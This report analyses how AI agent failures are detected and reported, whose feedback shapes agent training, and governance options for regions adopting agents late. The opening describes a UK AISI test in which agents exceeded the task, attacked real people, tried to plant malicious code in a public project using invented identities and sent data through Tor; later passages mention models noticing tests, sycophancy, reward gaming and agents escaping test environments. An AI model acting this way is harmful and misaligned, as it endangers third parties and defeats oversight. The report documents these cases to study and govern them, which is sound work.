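In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a hacking challenge on simulated networks, running it 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs went beyond the task and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to press the person in charge to accept it.

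Even AISI, a specialist institute, took about three days to notice the behaviour, which began on 25 July. Its security team spotted it on 28 July through general security monitoring, because an agent had sent data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had nothing in place to watch the agents as they worked. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Outside AISI, the person in charge of the software project refused the code, and a member of the public who found it suspicious opened it only in an isolated environment. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since scanned around 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour.

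Very few users could have found this. AISI had complete logs, a security team and the authority to stop everything at once. Someone running the same agent from a phone would have seen only whether it finished the task.

The test provides little evidence of how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. Its investigation found no resulting real-world harm, so the case is closer to what the OECD calls a hazard and doesn't belong in a count of harmful failures. Listing it as a British incident would also make Britain look more dangerous because it ran the test.

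A forecaster should record how people discovered each failure, and separate cases found in tests from those reported by users or other people affected. The reporting probability applies only to failures in ordinary use. For tests, the denominator is the number of runs, and an institute that publishes its results may disclose nearly everything it finds.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

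A few outside evaluators now work inside AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as organisations that would do similar work there.

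These arrangements are small and have narrow aims. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (finding a way to score well without doing what the developers wanted).

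OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators and its decision to act without being forced to.

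All of these organisations have their headquarters in the United States or Britain, as do AISI and the two developers. Serious failures that only experts with special access can detect will therefore mostly be noticed in those two countries, wherever people use the agents.

### What a few testers can catch for everyone

That concentration matters less for faults in a model used everywhere. An agent that deceives people when a task is too hard may do so in any country, and the developer can change the model for all its users at once by retraining it. Testers can also find rare or hidden behaviour much more easily than users can, because they can run the same task many times and read every step.

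Confirming that a failure has been fixed is harder than confirming that it happened. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when AISI replayed the July scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

These testers can't catch other failures because the causes are local. An agent may misread a request in Bengali, fill in a tax form using another country's rules or get stuck on a local bank's website. The stated aims of the Apollo and Transluce pilots don't cover such failures. Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI also can't see what happens with other companies' models, including the Chinese open-weight models that some local firms build their products on. If a developer fixes a fault in an open-weight model, anyone running an older copy still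 has the fault until they replace it.

Slow harm can also go unnoticed. A six-week review can't show whether a year of small errors in loan applications has left one district with less credit. People refused a loan may never learn that an agent was involved, so users' reports may not reveal the harm either. Finding this kind of harm takes a survey or records from the lenders.

Agents make 10 serious errors per 10,000 tasks in Region A and 15 in Region B. Suppose that 10 of B's errors come from the same faults in the model as A's, and the other five come from language and local services. If evaluators find only the shared faults and help developers halve the resulting errors, the rate falls to 5 in A and 10 in B. The share of errors that people fail to catch or reverse in time stays at a tenth in A and a fifth in B.

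| | Region A before | Region A after | Region B before | Region B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors per 10,000 tasks | 10 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Harmful failures per week | 10,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Recorded failures per week | 100 | 50 | 9 | 6 |

Both regions are better off, and B has 3,000 fewer harmful failures a week without anyone there having reported one. But B now has more harmful failures than A, and half of its remaining errors have causes that testers elsewhere were not looking for. A would still appear in the database to have eight times as many failures as B.

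## Working out whose feedback shapes training

Developers also learn how well their agents work from feedback data, which they collect in much larger amounts than incident reports and use to train new versions. Region B is likely to supply less than its share of this data too. If users rate 2% of tasks in Region A and 1% in Region B, only 13% of the ratings come from B. Whether that makes agents worse for people in B depends on how much ratings count compared with everything else developers train on.

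### Five sources of feedback

A model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training that follows. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, it writes answers to a request, reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals might measure whether an answer is correct, safe or liked by users. OpenAI chooses the signals and how much each one counts, so it controls how much users influence the model.

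| Source | Who supplies it | Who sets the rules | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid ratings | Contractors | The developer | Anyone the developer doesn't hire |
| User ratings | Users who press a button | Each user | People who never rate, and most business users |
| Usage logs | Users whose data the developer may use | The developer, by deciding what counts as success | Most business users, and people who opt out |
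| Written principles | The developer's staff | The same staff | Nearly all users |
| Practice tasks | Specialist firms and the developer's staff | Whoever writes the task and its scoring | People whose websites and work nobody copies |

Some paid raters live in poorer countries, which can make a developer's data look more representative than it is. Suppose a rater in Nairobi works from a guide, written in California, under which an agent should book the cheapest flight without asking. She would rather it asked first, but she has to mark asking as a mistake. The developer learns from her rating how well she applied the guide, but nothing about what people in Kenya want. Paid raters can still give their own views if the developer asks them to choose the answers they prefer. A forecaster needs to know what instructions the raters had, and whose view prevailed when a rater disagreed with the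 instructions. Sometimes an AI does the rating. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) lists UltraFeedback, a popular public dataset, as user requests with AI feedback.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records the user's opinion, but the developer may not be allowed to train on it. OpenAI does not train on data from business or API customers unless they opt in. On personal plans, it trains on conversations unless the user turns this off, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. Anthropic asks consumers to choose whether it may train on their chats and coding sessions. The law can exclude more people, for instance by requiring consent or keeping a product out of a country.

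Usage logs can capture how people respond to an agent even if nobody presses a feedback button. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, turns people's responses to the work of its coding agent, Composer, into reward signals. This lets it release a retrained version as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. Cursor decides which of the users' reactions mean that the agent did well.

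OpenAI's Model Spec sets out written principles for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company starts from these principles and uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach the model how to apply them.

Practice tasks with automatic scoring probably matter most in training agents. The agent attempts a task in a copy of a website or program, and software checks the result. Jackson and colleagues say that models like Composer are trained primarily in simulated coding environments. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments in a year.

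### How user ratings changed GPT-4o and Composer

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The small group of users who tried the update before release liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and released the update.

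This is good evidence that ratings can help change a deployed model for everyone, including people who never rate anything. Several changes happened at once, so nobody can say how much of the effect came from ratings. OpenAI's account doesn't break down the ratings by country, so the case doesn't show that any region dominated.

The closest evidence for an agent comes from Composer. Jackson and colleagues compared versions on live users and found that training on user reactions raised the share of the agent's edits that people kept by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. The training also taught Composer to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this and adjusted the scoring.

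User reactions, and how a company scores them, can therefore affect how readily an agent acts without asking. People in different regions might want different amounts of caution. Someone who could lose a month's savings to a mistaken payment has more reason to want an agent that asks first than someone whose bank would refund it.

### Region B's share of the ratings

Region A's users rate 2% of their 100 million weekly tasks, or 2 million. Region B's users rate 1% of their 30 million, or 300,000, which is 13% of all ratings. B's share of ratings is larger than its share of recorded failures (8%), but smaller than its share of tasks (23%), users (37.5%), harmful failures (47%) and working-age people (75%).

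The rules on business data could raise or lower B's share. Organisations are far more likely than individuals to use OpenAI's coding agent, so the default rules leave out many of the heaviest users. Suppose accounts that share no data carry out 60% of A's tasks and 20% of B's. A would then supply 800,000 ratings and B 240,000, raising B's share to 23%. But many people in B may use agents through a bank or phone company that builds its service on a developer's programming interface. If that raised the excluded portion of B's tasks to 80%, B would supply 60,000 ratings, or 7% of the total.

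A developer can correct for low numbers by giving each of B's ratings more weight, as polling firms do with groups that seldom answer:

weight = [target share / (1 − target share)] × (A's ratings / B's ratings)

For B to count in proportion to its 37.5% of users, the weight is (0.375 / 0.625) × (2,000,000 / 300,000), or 4.

Suppose the developer wants to know whether an agent should ask before every payment, and 40% of raters in A and 80% in B say it should. The margins in the last column are 95% ranges for a question with 230 ratings, 200 from A and 30 from B.

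| B counts in proportion to its | B's share | Weight of a B rating | Want the agent to ask | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings (no reweighting) | 13% | 1 | 45% | ±6 points |
| Tasks | 23% | 2 | 49% | ±6 points |
| Users | 37.5% | 4 | 55% | ±7 points |
| Harmful failures | 47% | 6 | 59% | ±8 points |
| Working-age people | 75% | 20 | 70% | ±11 points |

The decision changes once B counts for more than 25%. With only 230 ratings, the first three results are too close to 50% to settle it.

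The right weight for each region's feedback can't be calculated by formula, because it depends on whom the agent is meant to serve. Weighting by number of tasks is reasonable for keeping present users happy, and weighting by harmful failures is reasonable for a decision about safety. Weighting by population might suit a default that will still apply when many more people use agents. The developer could also avoid choosing a weight by setting a different default in each region.

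Reweighting can't supply opinions that nobody gave. If all of B's users live in cities, as in the earlier example, a weight of 20 multiplies the influence of city people but adds no opinions from the countryside. It also multiplies mistakes. If three of B's 30 raters pressed "yes" when they meant "no", their mistakes would raise B's result by 10 points and the population-weighted total by 7.5.

Small groups produce few ratings on any one kind of task. A language group with 20,000 users, each running 10 tasks a week, would produce about 2,000 ratings a week if users rated one task in 100. If one task in 200 involved a tax form, only 10 of those ratings would concern tax forms. If eight of the 10 were positive, the true share could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Measuring a share of 80% to within five points takes roughly 250 ratings, which this group would need six months to produce. By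 then the developer would probably have changed the agent. Even Cursor, which collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) for each round of training, finds the signal noisy and needs large batches to make progress.

Collecting more ratings is therefore better than relying on heavy weights. If B's users rated 4% of their tasks, B would supply 37.5% of ratings without any reweighting. A developer that can't get users to rate that often could pay a random sample of them to do it.

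### Does it matter who gives the feedback?

Early research measured whose views models resembled. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic built GlobalOpinionQA, a set of questions from international opinion surveys, and compared a model's answers with those of people in many countries. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. The comparison couldn't separate the effect of feedback from that of the text the model had learned from.

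PRISM, a dataset from 2024, collected preferences directly from 1,500 people, who made 27,172 comparisons of chatbot answers, 99% of them in English. It still drew on far more people than an earlier public dataset, in which 115 people supplied 169,352 comparisons, all in English. Zhang, Milli and colleagues report these figures in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). They also built a larger dataset, called Community Alignment.

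Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose the best of four answers to each. The answers differed in whether they reflected religious and traditional values or secular ones, and in whether they stressed economic and physical security or personal freedom. People's preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all of their answers leaned towards secular values and personal freedom. The models' answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

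This uniformity also limits what a model can learn from ratings. Developers usually ask people to choose among model-generated answers. In 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four answers contained none that favoured tradition, or none that favoured security. Raters who wanted such an answer could not choose it, so the data did not include their preference. Asking one model to write four answers with diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. In tests with an AI judge in place of human raters, models trained on ordinary sets barely moved towards the values the judge favoured, whereas models trained on the diverse sets beat their original versions on those values about 70% to 90% of the time.

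The same could happen with agents. If every plan an agent proposes requires a credit card, people in B who pay by mobile money can only pick the least bad one. Recruiting more raters in B would not reveal the problem unless the developer also offered them different plans or let them explain what was missing.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether raters' identity matters, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then trained copies of seven models on ratings from different groups. Copies trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than copies trained on men's. Copies scored higher for emotional awareness when trained on ratings from liberals rather than conservatives, and from white people rather than Black people. The differences were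 only about 3 to 5 percentage points. Ali and colleagues did not train separate copies on American and German ratings, so the study is evidence that raters' identity matters but does not measure the gap between countries.

How a developer combines ratings can matter more than who gives them. Raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, and keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 50% more than using the majority's verdict. A majority vote would usually erase B's view in a pool where A supplies 87% of the ratings.

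Newer studies show that people in different countries want different things from a chatbot and that models often fail to reflect this. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026), 57% of American medical professionals preferred that a chatbot adapt its answers across languages rather than keep them the same, compared with 47% in Spain and 35% in Germany. Eleven open-weight models showed no such difference when told to answer as people from those countries.

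Some evidence also suggests that a model doesn't simply reflect the values of its home country. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models with people's answers to a world survey of values. None of the three was closest to its home country's population.

All these studies concern chatbots, and most collect people's views on values or style. Training an agent to book a bus ticket requires information about how the bus company's website works, and people's opinions about religion or family provide little of that.

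### Where agents get their practice

Public collections of practice tasks begin with lists of websites. *InSTA* (2025) started with more than 300 million sites and kept the million that ranked highest by PageRank, a measure of how many other sites link to them. After removing 85% as unsuitable, it had a model write tasks for the remaining 150,000. This coverage is broad, but a district tax office in B that few sites link to would probably not make the list.

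*WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) combines ten earlier collections, including InSTA's, into 292,092 tasks on 127,645 websites. About half of the tasks are on 20 sites, which average roughly 7,300 tasks each, while the rest average little more than one. The tasks are public, so a forecaster could draw 500 at random and record the country and language of each site. This would take a few days and measure regional bias in practice tasks better than any figure on user ratings.

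Important local services can also be missing because developers restrict what an agent does in training. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) describes a small Microsoft agent trained on 145,000 recorded attempts at tasks, using websites drawn from two public lists. Its developers selected tasks that needed no login and stopped the agent before it paid for anything, used personal information or did something hard to reverse. These precautions are sensible, but they exclude most of what people do with banks and government offices. Developers could make up for this in A by hiring testers or working with the banks, but they have less reason to do so in B, where there are fewer users to pay for it.

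Commercial practice tasks are harder to inspect because developers buy them privately. Barber and Denain's examples include copies of Airbnb, Excel and a Bloomberg financial terminal. Their interviewees expected rapid growth in tasks based on office work, such as expense reports and customer records. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, a good copy of a complex product like Slack can cost $300,000, and each task costs $200 to $2,000. These prices give developers a strong reason to start with software that many paying customers use.

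Some practice data comes from developers' own offices. Roytburg (2026) reported that Meta is recording mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on its US employees' computers. Meta wants to build agents that do work tasks on their own, according to Geo News' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). Developers' tests can be similarly skewed. eWeek's *Inside OpenAI’s New Experiment* (2026) describes how OpenAI has asked contractors to upload real work from their past and present jobs to test its models on. The tests will therefore reflect the jobs those contractors have had.

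The data used in later stages of training also contains less about particular places. Sahu and colleagues used a model to label several popular public datasets and found content tied to a culture in 65% of general text, 12% of instruction-following data, 18% of preference data and under 1% of reasoning data. Much of the later data is mathematics and programming. People often disagreed about what counted as cultural, so these percentages are rough, but the drop is too large to be a labelling error. Companies' private data may differ.

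### Do early adopters fix the defaults?

A common worry is that early adopters will settle how agents behave before anyone else adopts them. This would happen only if four things were true.

| Condition | Evidence for chatbots | Evidence for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Early adopters supply most of the feedback | Strong for one large public collection | Likely, given where people use agents |
| Feedback changes behaviour | Yes, as with GPT-4o | Yes, for one coding agent |
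| Different people's feedback leads to different behaviour | Yes, for groups within countries | None found |
| The difference lasts once others adopt | None found | None found |

The evidence for the first condition comes from *Whose Facts Count?* (2026), which examined 600 conversations from a site where people compare chatbots. Of these, 76.3% were in English, though only about 26% of internet users are English speakers. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each. The conversations date from 2023, so later ones may include a wider mix of languages.

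How long an early lead lasts depends on how long developers keep using old data. Suppose Region A's ratings stay at 2 million a week while Region B's double every year from 300,000. If a developer trains only on recent ratings, B will supply half of them after about 2.7 years. If it pools every rating from now on, B will take about 4.4 years to reach half. Anthropic keeps data for up to five years when users allow training on it, so pooling ratings for that long is at least possible. Cursor's five-hourly updates are closer to training only on recent ratings, because they use reactions to the version people have just been using.

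Practice tasks are also replaced over time. Barber and Denain's interviewees described discarding a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. Whether the next task involves an American or a Kenyan payroll system depends on who is buying, so later adopters could still be at a disadvantage even though nothing from the early years remains in use.

Early adopters therefore seem more likely to influence which services an agent handles well than to set its manners or values permanently, and even their influence on services is limited.

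Skills learned in one place often work elsewhere. When Bai and colleagues trained a small agent on WebGym, its success rate on websites it had never seen rose from 26.2% to 42.9%. This is direct evidence that agents' skills can transfer to new websites, though not specifically to new countries. For chatbots, *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) predicts that English-centred training will keep improving scores on tasks that depend little on language, but finds that understanding of less common cultures lags behind. Agents also still do worse in many languages, so the transfer is incomplete.

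Written principles could also protect people who supply few ratings. A rule that an agent must confirm every payment would apply in B even if most raters in A disliked it. But training doesn't always produce the behavior the principles call for. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Developers can also choose to gather feedback from people who rarely use their products. Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries, 66% of them not in English. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) covers all 22 Arab League countries and had people check the preferences. Both are for chatbots. For agents, *GTA* generated practice tasks from Italian, German and Japanese websites as well as English ones, so automatic task generation need not be limited to English.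 Copying the websites may also get cheaper. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), an AI model rebuilt real websites from screenshots as practice versions, though one of Barber and Denain's interviewees warned that many AI-made copies are too buggy to be useful.

Finally, local firms can retrain open-weight models. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) found that such training brought chatbots' questions closer in style to those of people in every country tested. It helped less with the choice of topics, where only two of the trained versions did better than a model given better instructions. Retraining can change agents too. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor built Composer 2.5 from Kimi 2.5, an open-weight Chinese model. Monjur and colleagues trained small agents on 450 example tasks, and the agents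 improved most in low-resource languages.

At Barber and Denain's prices, one copied website and 450 tasks would cost between $110,000 and $920,000. A large bank or phone company could easily afford that, but the smallest language groups would probably need a public body or a charity to pay.

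## Setting governance priorities when adoption is uneven

A public body or charity could spend the same money on local practice tasks, internet access, a complaints office or people to test agents on local services. A government with few regulators can't do all of these at once, and people disagree about which should come first.

### Four views on what should come first

The World Bank wants poorer countries to widen access to AI quickly. In its *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), chief economist Indermit Gill says they "must hurry" because AI is spreading faster than electricity or the internet did. The Bank argues that countries that delay would miss out on productivity gains. Its *World Development Report 2026* (2026) projects that, if current trends continue, these gains will be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in developing ones.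 Wider adoption in advanced economies accounts for about two-thirds of the difference.

Access may not lead to much use. Kenyan households that got a free grid connection used very little power, and in the World Bank's surveys, firms in developing countries most often cite a lack of knowledge or the expense as their reason for not using AI. Where access does lead to use, that use may be less safe. In the running example, each task in Region B is three times as likely to end in harm as one in Region A.

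Others want safeguards in place before AI spreads. In 2026 a group of activists argued in Kenya's High Court that deploying AI rapidly without safeguards threatens constitutional rights. In its chapter on regulation, the World Bank similarly argues that the benefits of AI arrive slowly, as skills and infrastructure improve, but that harm can spread as soon as a government builds AI into an existing service. In one of its examples, a government system denied a 67-year-old widow subsidised grain because it confused her late husband, a street vendor, with a restaurant owner who shared part of his name. Journalists and civil society groups later found thousands of similar errors.

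People start using AI before their governments have prepared for it. The World Bank cites a survey of judicial workers in 96 countries in which 44% had used AI at work and only 9% had received guidance on it. A country that prepares first could spend years writing rules for agents its officials already use, and would write them before seeing how agents fail there.

Lawmakers in California and New York have in effect focused on the few companies that build the most powerful models. These companies' fixes help users even in countries with no AI regulator, but do little about faults with local causes. This approach also leaves most countries relying on regulators who are accountable to voters elsewhere.

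Late adoption can also be an advantage. The World Bank suggests that developing countries act as "fast followers", watching what works elsewhere and adapting only that. This is sensible for expensive or untested laws. It works less well for learning about failures, because Region A's experience is of little use for understanding agents that work in Bengali or deal with Region B's banks. Region B may also have little time to wait. If use there doubles every year, it will be five times as high in about 2.3 years.

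The World Bank supports quick adoption, early safeguards and learning from others all at once. A country can do all three if it moves fast where mistakes are easy to undo, such as in drafting letters, and slowly where an agent decides who gets a loan or a food ration. They compete when there is only enough money for one.

### What the World Bank recommends

The World Bank advises developing countries to adopt existing AI tools, adapt them to local languages and conditions, and only later try to advance the technology itself. It expects adapting to bring the largest benefits, and considers building the most powerful models unrealistic for most countries in the near future. It divides the government's work into three roles.

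| Role | Main recommendations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Helping others use AI | Provide electricity, internet access and basic education. Tell firms which tools work. Offer low-cost tools in local languages. Avoid taxes that favour software over workers. Widen access to computing power, data, technical training and finance. | Phone purchases in Kenya rose by 200% after the government removed a 16% tax on handsets |
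| Using AI in public services | Digitise and connect records. Train staff. Test products before and after buying them. Buy local products where local knowledge matters. | Rwanda lets agencies ask firms to solve a problem instead of specifying the technology |
| Regulating AI | Start with voluntary standards and existing laws. Add new rules where gaps remain. Keep them compatible with other countries' rules. | The Philippines used a 2012 cybercrime law to block the chatbot Grok until its developer added safeguards |

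The advice on testing matters most for harm rates. Before buying an AI system, an agency should find out how well its staff do the task now, what data the system was trained on, and how it performs on local cases. It should check results separately for different regions and groups, and repeat the tests once the system is in use. For example, a medical tool in Nigeria that was trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. About 80% of the low- and lower-middle-income countries in the World Bank's survey had no way, or only basic ways, to evaluate their AI systems.

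The World Bank also wants contracts that let a government leave a supplier and take its data with it. Otherwise a cheap trial can turn into a long commitment, because settings and connections to other systems build up around the product and are hard to replace. Several governments could agree to buy only tools that meet common standards for auditing and switching suppliers, the way Gavi, the vaccine alliance, pools poorer countries' demand for vaccines.

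One of its cheapest suggestions is to make government websites easier for AI systems to use. Researchers asked four language models about 20 public services in each of 166 countries, and had agents try to use the official websites. The quality of the models' answers correlated closely with how digitised a government was, and was higher for English-speaking countries even after allowing for income. The agents' results were much harder to predict, and the World Bank attributes most of the variation to how each website was built. Governments can keep links stable, set out procedures step by step, publish text instead of scanned pages and check that security settings don't block legitimate agents. They can do this without AI developers' cooperation, and it addresses local failures that testers in California or London are unlikely to find.

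Voluntary standards are a weaker part of the plan. They require fewer staff than new laws, and experts can update them quickly. But the World Bank accepts that companies may have little reason to follow them when safety costs money, and only a third of the members of the main international committee on AI standards come from developing countries.

Existing laws are useful only if someone enforces them. In low-income countries, 43% of data protection authorities strongly disagreed that their budget was adequate, compared with 15% in high-income ones. Small markets also have limited bargaining power. When a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta in 2025, the company said it might withdraw from the country. The Philippines had more success when it blocked Grok, and it lifted the block after five days. That case involved a single obvious fault that the developer could fix quickly.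 Small regulators may have the best chance of winning disputes of this kind.

### Who must report serious incidents

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide or deploy "high-risk" systems, which include some used in health, finance and hiring, have to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" report them to the EU's AI Office. A firm that builds an agent on such a model does not have to report unless the agent counts as high-risk. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine or publish these reports, and that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

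The EU has also postponed most duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into products. Regulators are therefore unlikely to learn much from reports on high-risk systems before 2028. According to the World Bank, the wider changes to the Act resulted partly from industry pressure and partly from late technical standards.

Enforcement is further along for general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

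In the United States, California and New York have narrower laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) sets out the reporting rules in California's SB 53. New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the final version.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
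|---|---|---|
| In force | Already | From 1 January 2027 |
| Large developers | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Deadline for reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may be about to die | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

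The revenue threshold and penalties come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* notes that the new office may accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports, so New York's rules could still change in practice.

Both laws cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and neither requires public disclosure. California sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. Nearly all of the 19,000 weekly failures in the two invented regions, such as a Region B shopkeeper's agent paying the wrong supplier, would fall outside both laws. New York's office must also let the public report incidents, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, but the same threshold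 applies to their reports.

Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports or even encouraged voluntary ones. That finding needs rechecking, because the World Bank lists six economies outside the EU with AI laws that apply across all sectors: Japan, Kazakhstan, South Korea, Taiwan, Viet Nam and Uzbekistan. Four more countries, including Brazil and Nigeria, are debating similar laws. The text of each law, and of any regulations under it, would show whether companies there have to report incidents. Reporting duties that aren't specific to AI can also apply. For example, a bank may have to report a data breach whether or not an agent caused it.

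### What international agreements offer small regulators

Most countries have had little say in international AI rules. The World Bank cites a UN analysis of seven initiatives outside the UN system, which found that seven rich countries took part in all of them and 118 countries took part in none. The UN's own talks, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, are designed to include those 118 countries.

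In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). This gives countries with few agents a chance to influence the rules before they are settled, but it won't help people with more immediate problems, such as having to investigate a failed payment next month.

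The Paris Call could be more useful in practice. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it in November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. A shared alert could save a small regulator months of work if it arrives promptly and countries that did not sign can see it. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so alerts could miss many of the agents that people in those countries use.

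Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). Disclosure would help Region B most, particularly if companies had to report incidents by country and language. But the G20 is mainly large economies, so most countries with few agents would depend on others to represent them.

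Regulators can already work together without a new treaty. More than 130 data protection authorities belong to the Global Privacy Assembly, whose working group on enforcement led to a joint British and Australian investigation of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. Neighbouring countries with the same language could share one team to test agents. They should also check whether their trade agreements restrict governments from demanding source code. The World Bank warns that some do, which could prevent an audit after something goes wrong.

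### What each measure changes

The measures below affect different stages, from the use of agents to any resulting harm to reports of that harm. Some of the costs and precedents cited come from other fields.

| Measure | What it changes | Cost or precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Local-language testing | The harm rate, if someone fixes what it finds | About 190 hours for one person to review 765 tasks |
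| Funded reporting channels | The reporting probability | Outreach to Portuguese doctors raised reports of side effects about tenfold |
| Fixed monitoring sites | How accurately anyone knows the harm rate | Health agencies track flu through selected clinics |
| Monitoring of agent tools | How early anyone notices new kinds of use | A trial with UK financial authorities |
| Representative feedback panels | Whose preferences developers hear | About 250 ratings measure one preference to within five points |
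| Staged release | How many people meet a new fault before someone stops it | Supervised trials of financial products cost from $25,000 to over $1 million |
| Access subsidies | Adoption, and so exposure | A US programme paid up to $30 a month per household for internet access |

Fixed monitoring sites would be selected banks, clinics, shops or users who agree to share their agents' logs. The agents of the 640 volunteers described earlier would have about 100 harmful failures a year at Region B's harm rate. If a new safeguard halved that rate, the total would fall to about 50 the next year, a drop much too large to be explained by chance. Ordinary reports could not reliably show such a drop, because the share of failures that people report might also have changed.

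Monitoring agent tools takes few resources when the tools are public. *How are AI agents used?* found one tool for making financial trades whose downloads came mainly from Cyprus. A financial regulator there might want to know about it before receiving complaints. But the work is growing quickly. AI helped write 62% of new tool bundles in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025, so there may soon be too many for a small team to check by hand. Public data also exclude tools that companies build for their own use, such as a bank's in-house agent.

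Staged release depends on monitoring. Suppose a developer first offers a new agent to people who account for 1% of Region B's use. These users would give it 300,000 tasks a week, leading to about 90 harmful failures. If each failure had a 0.1% chance of being reported, the database would receive a report about once every 11 weeks. Unless someone was reading the logs, even a version that did twice as much harm would probably reach everyone else before anyone noticed the increase.

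Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision for a limited time, are one way to arrange this. A study of six AI sandboxes in countries including Brazil, Rwanda and Thailand found that they were most useful for teaching regulators how the systems work. The World Bank warns that sandboxes take staff away from ordinary supervision, and that companies may shape the rules if the regulator is passive.

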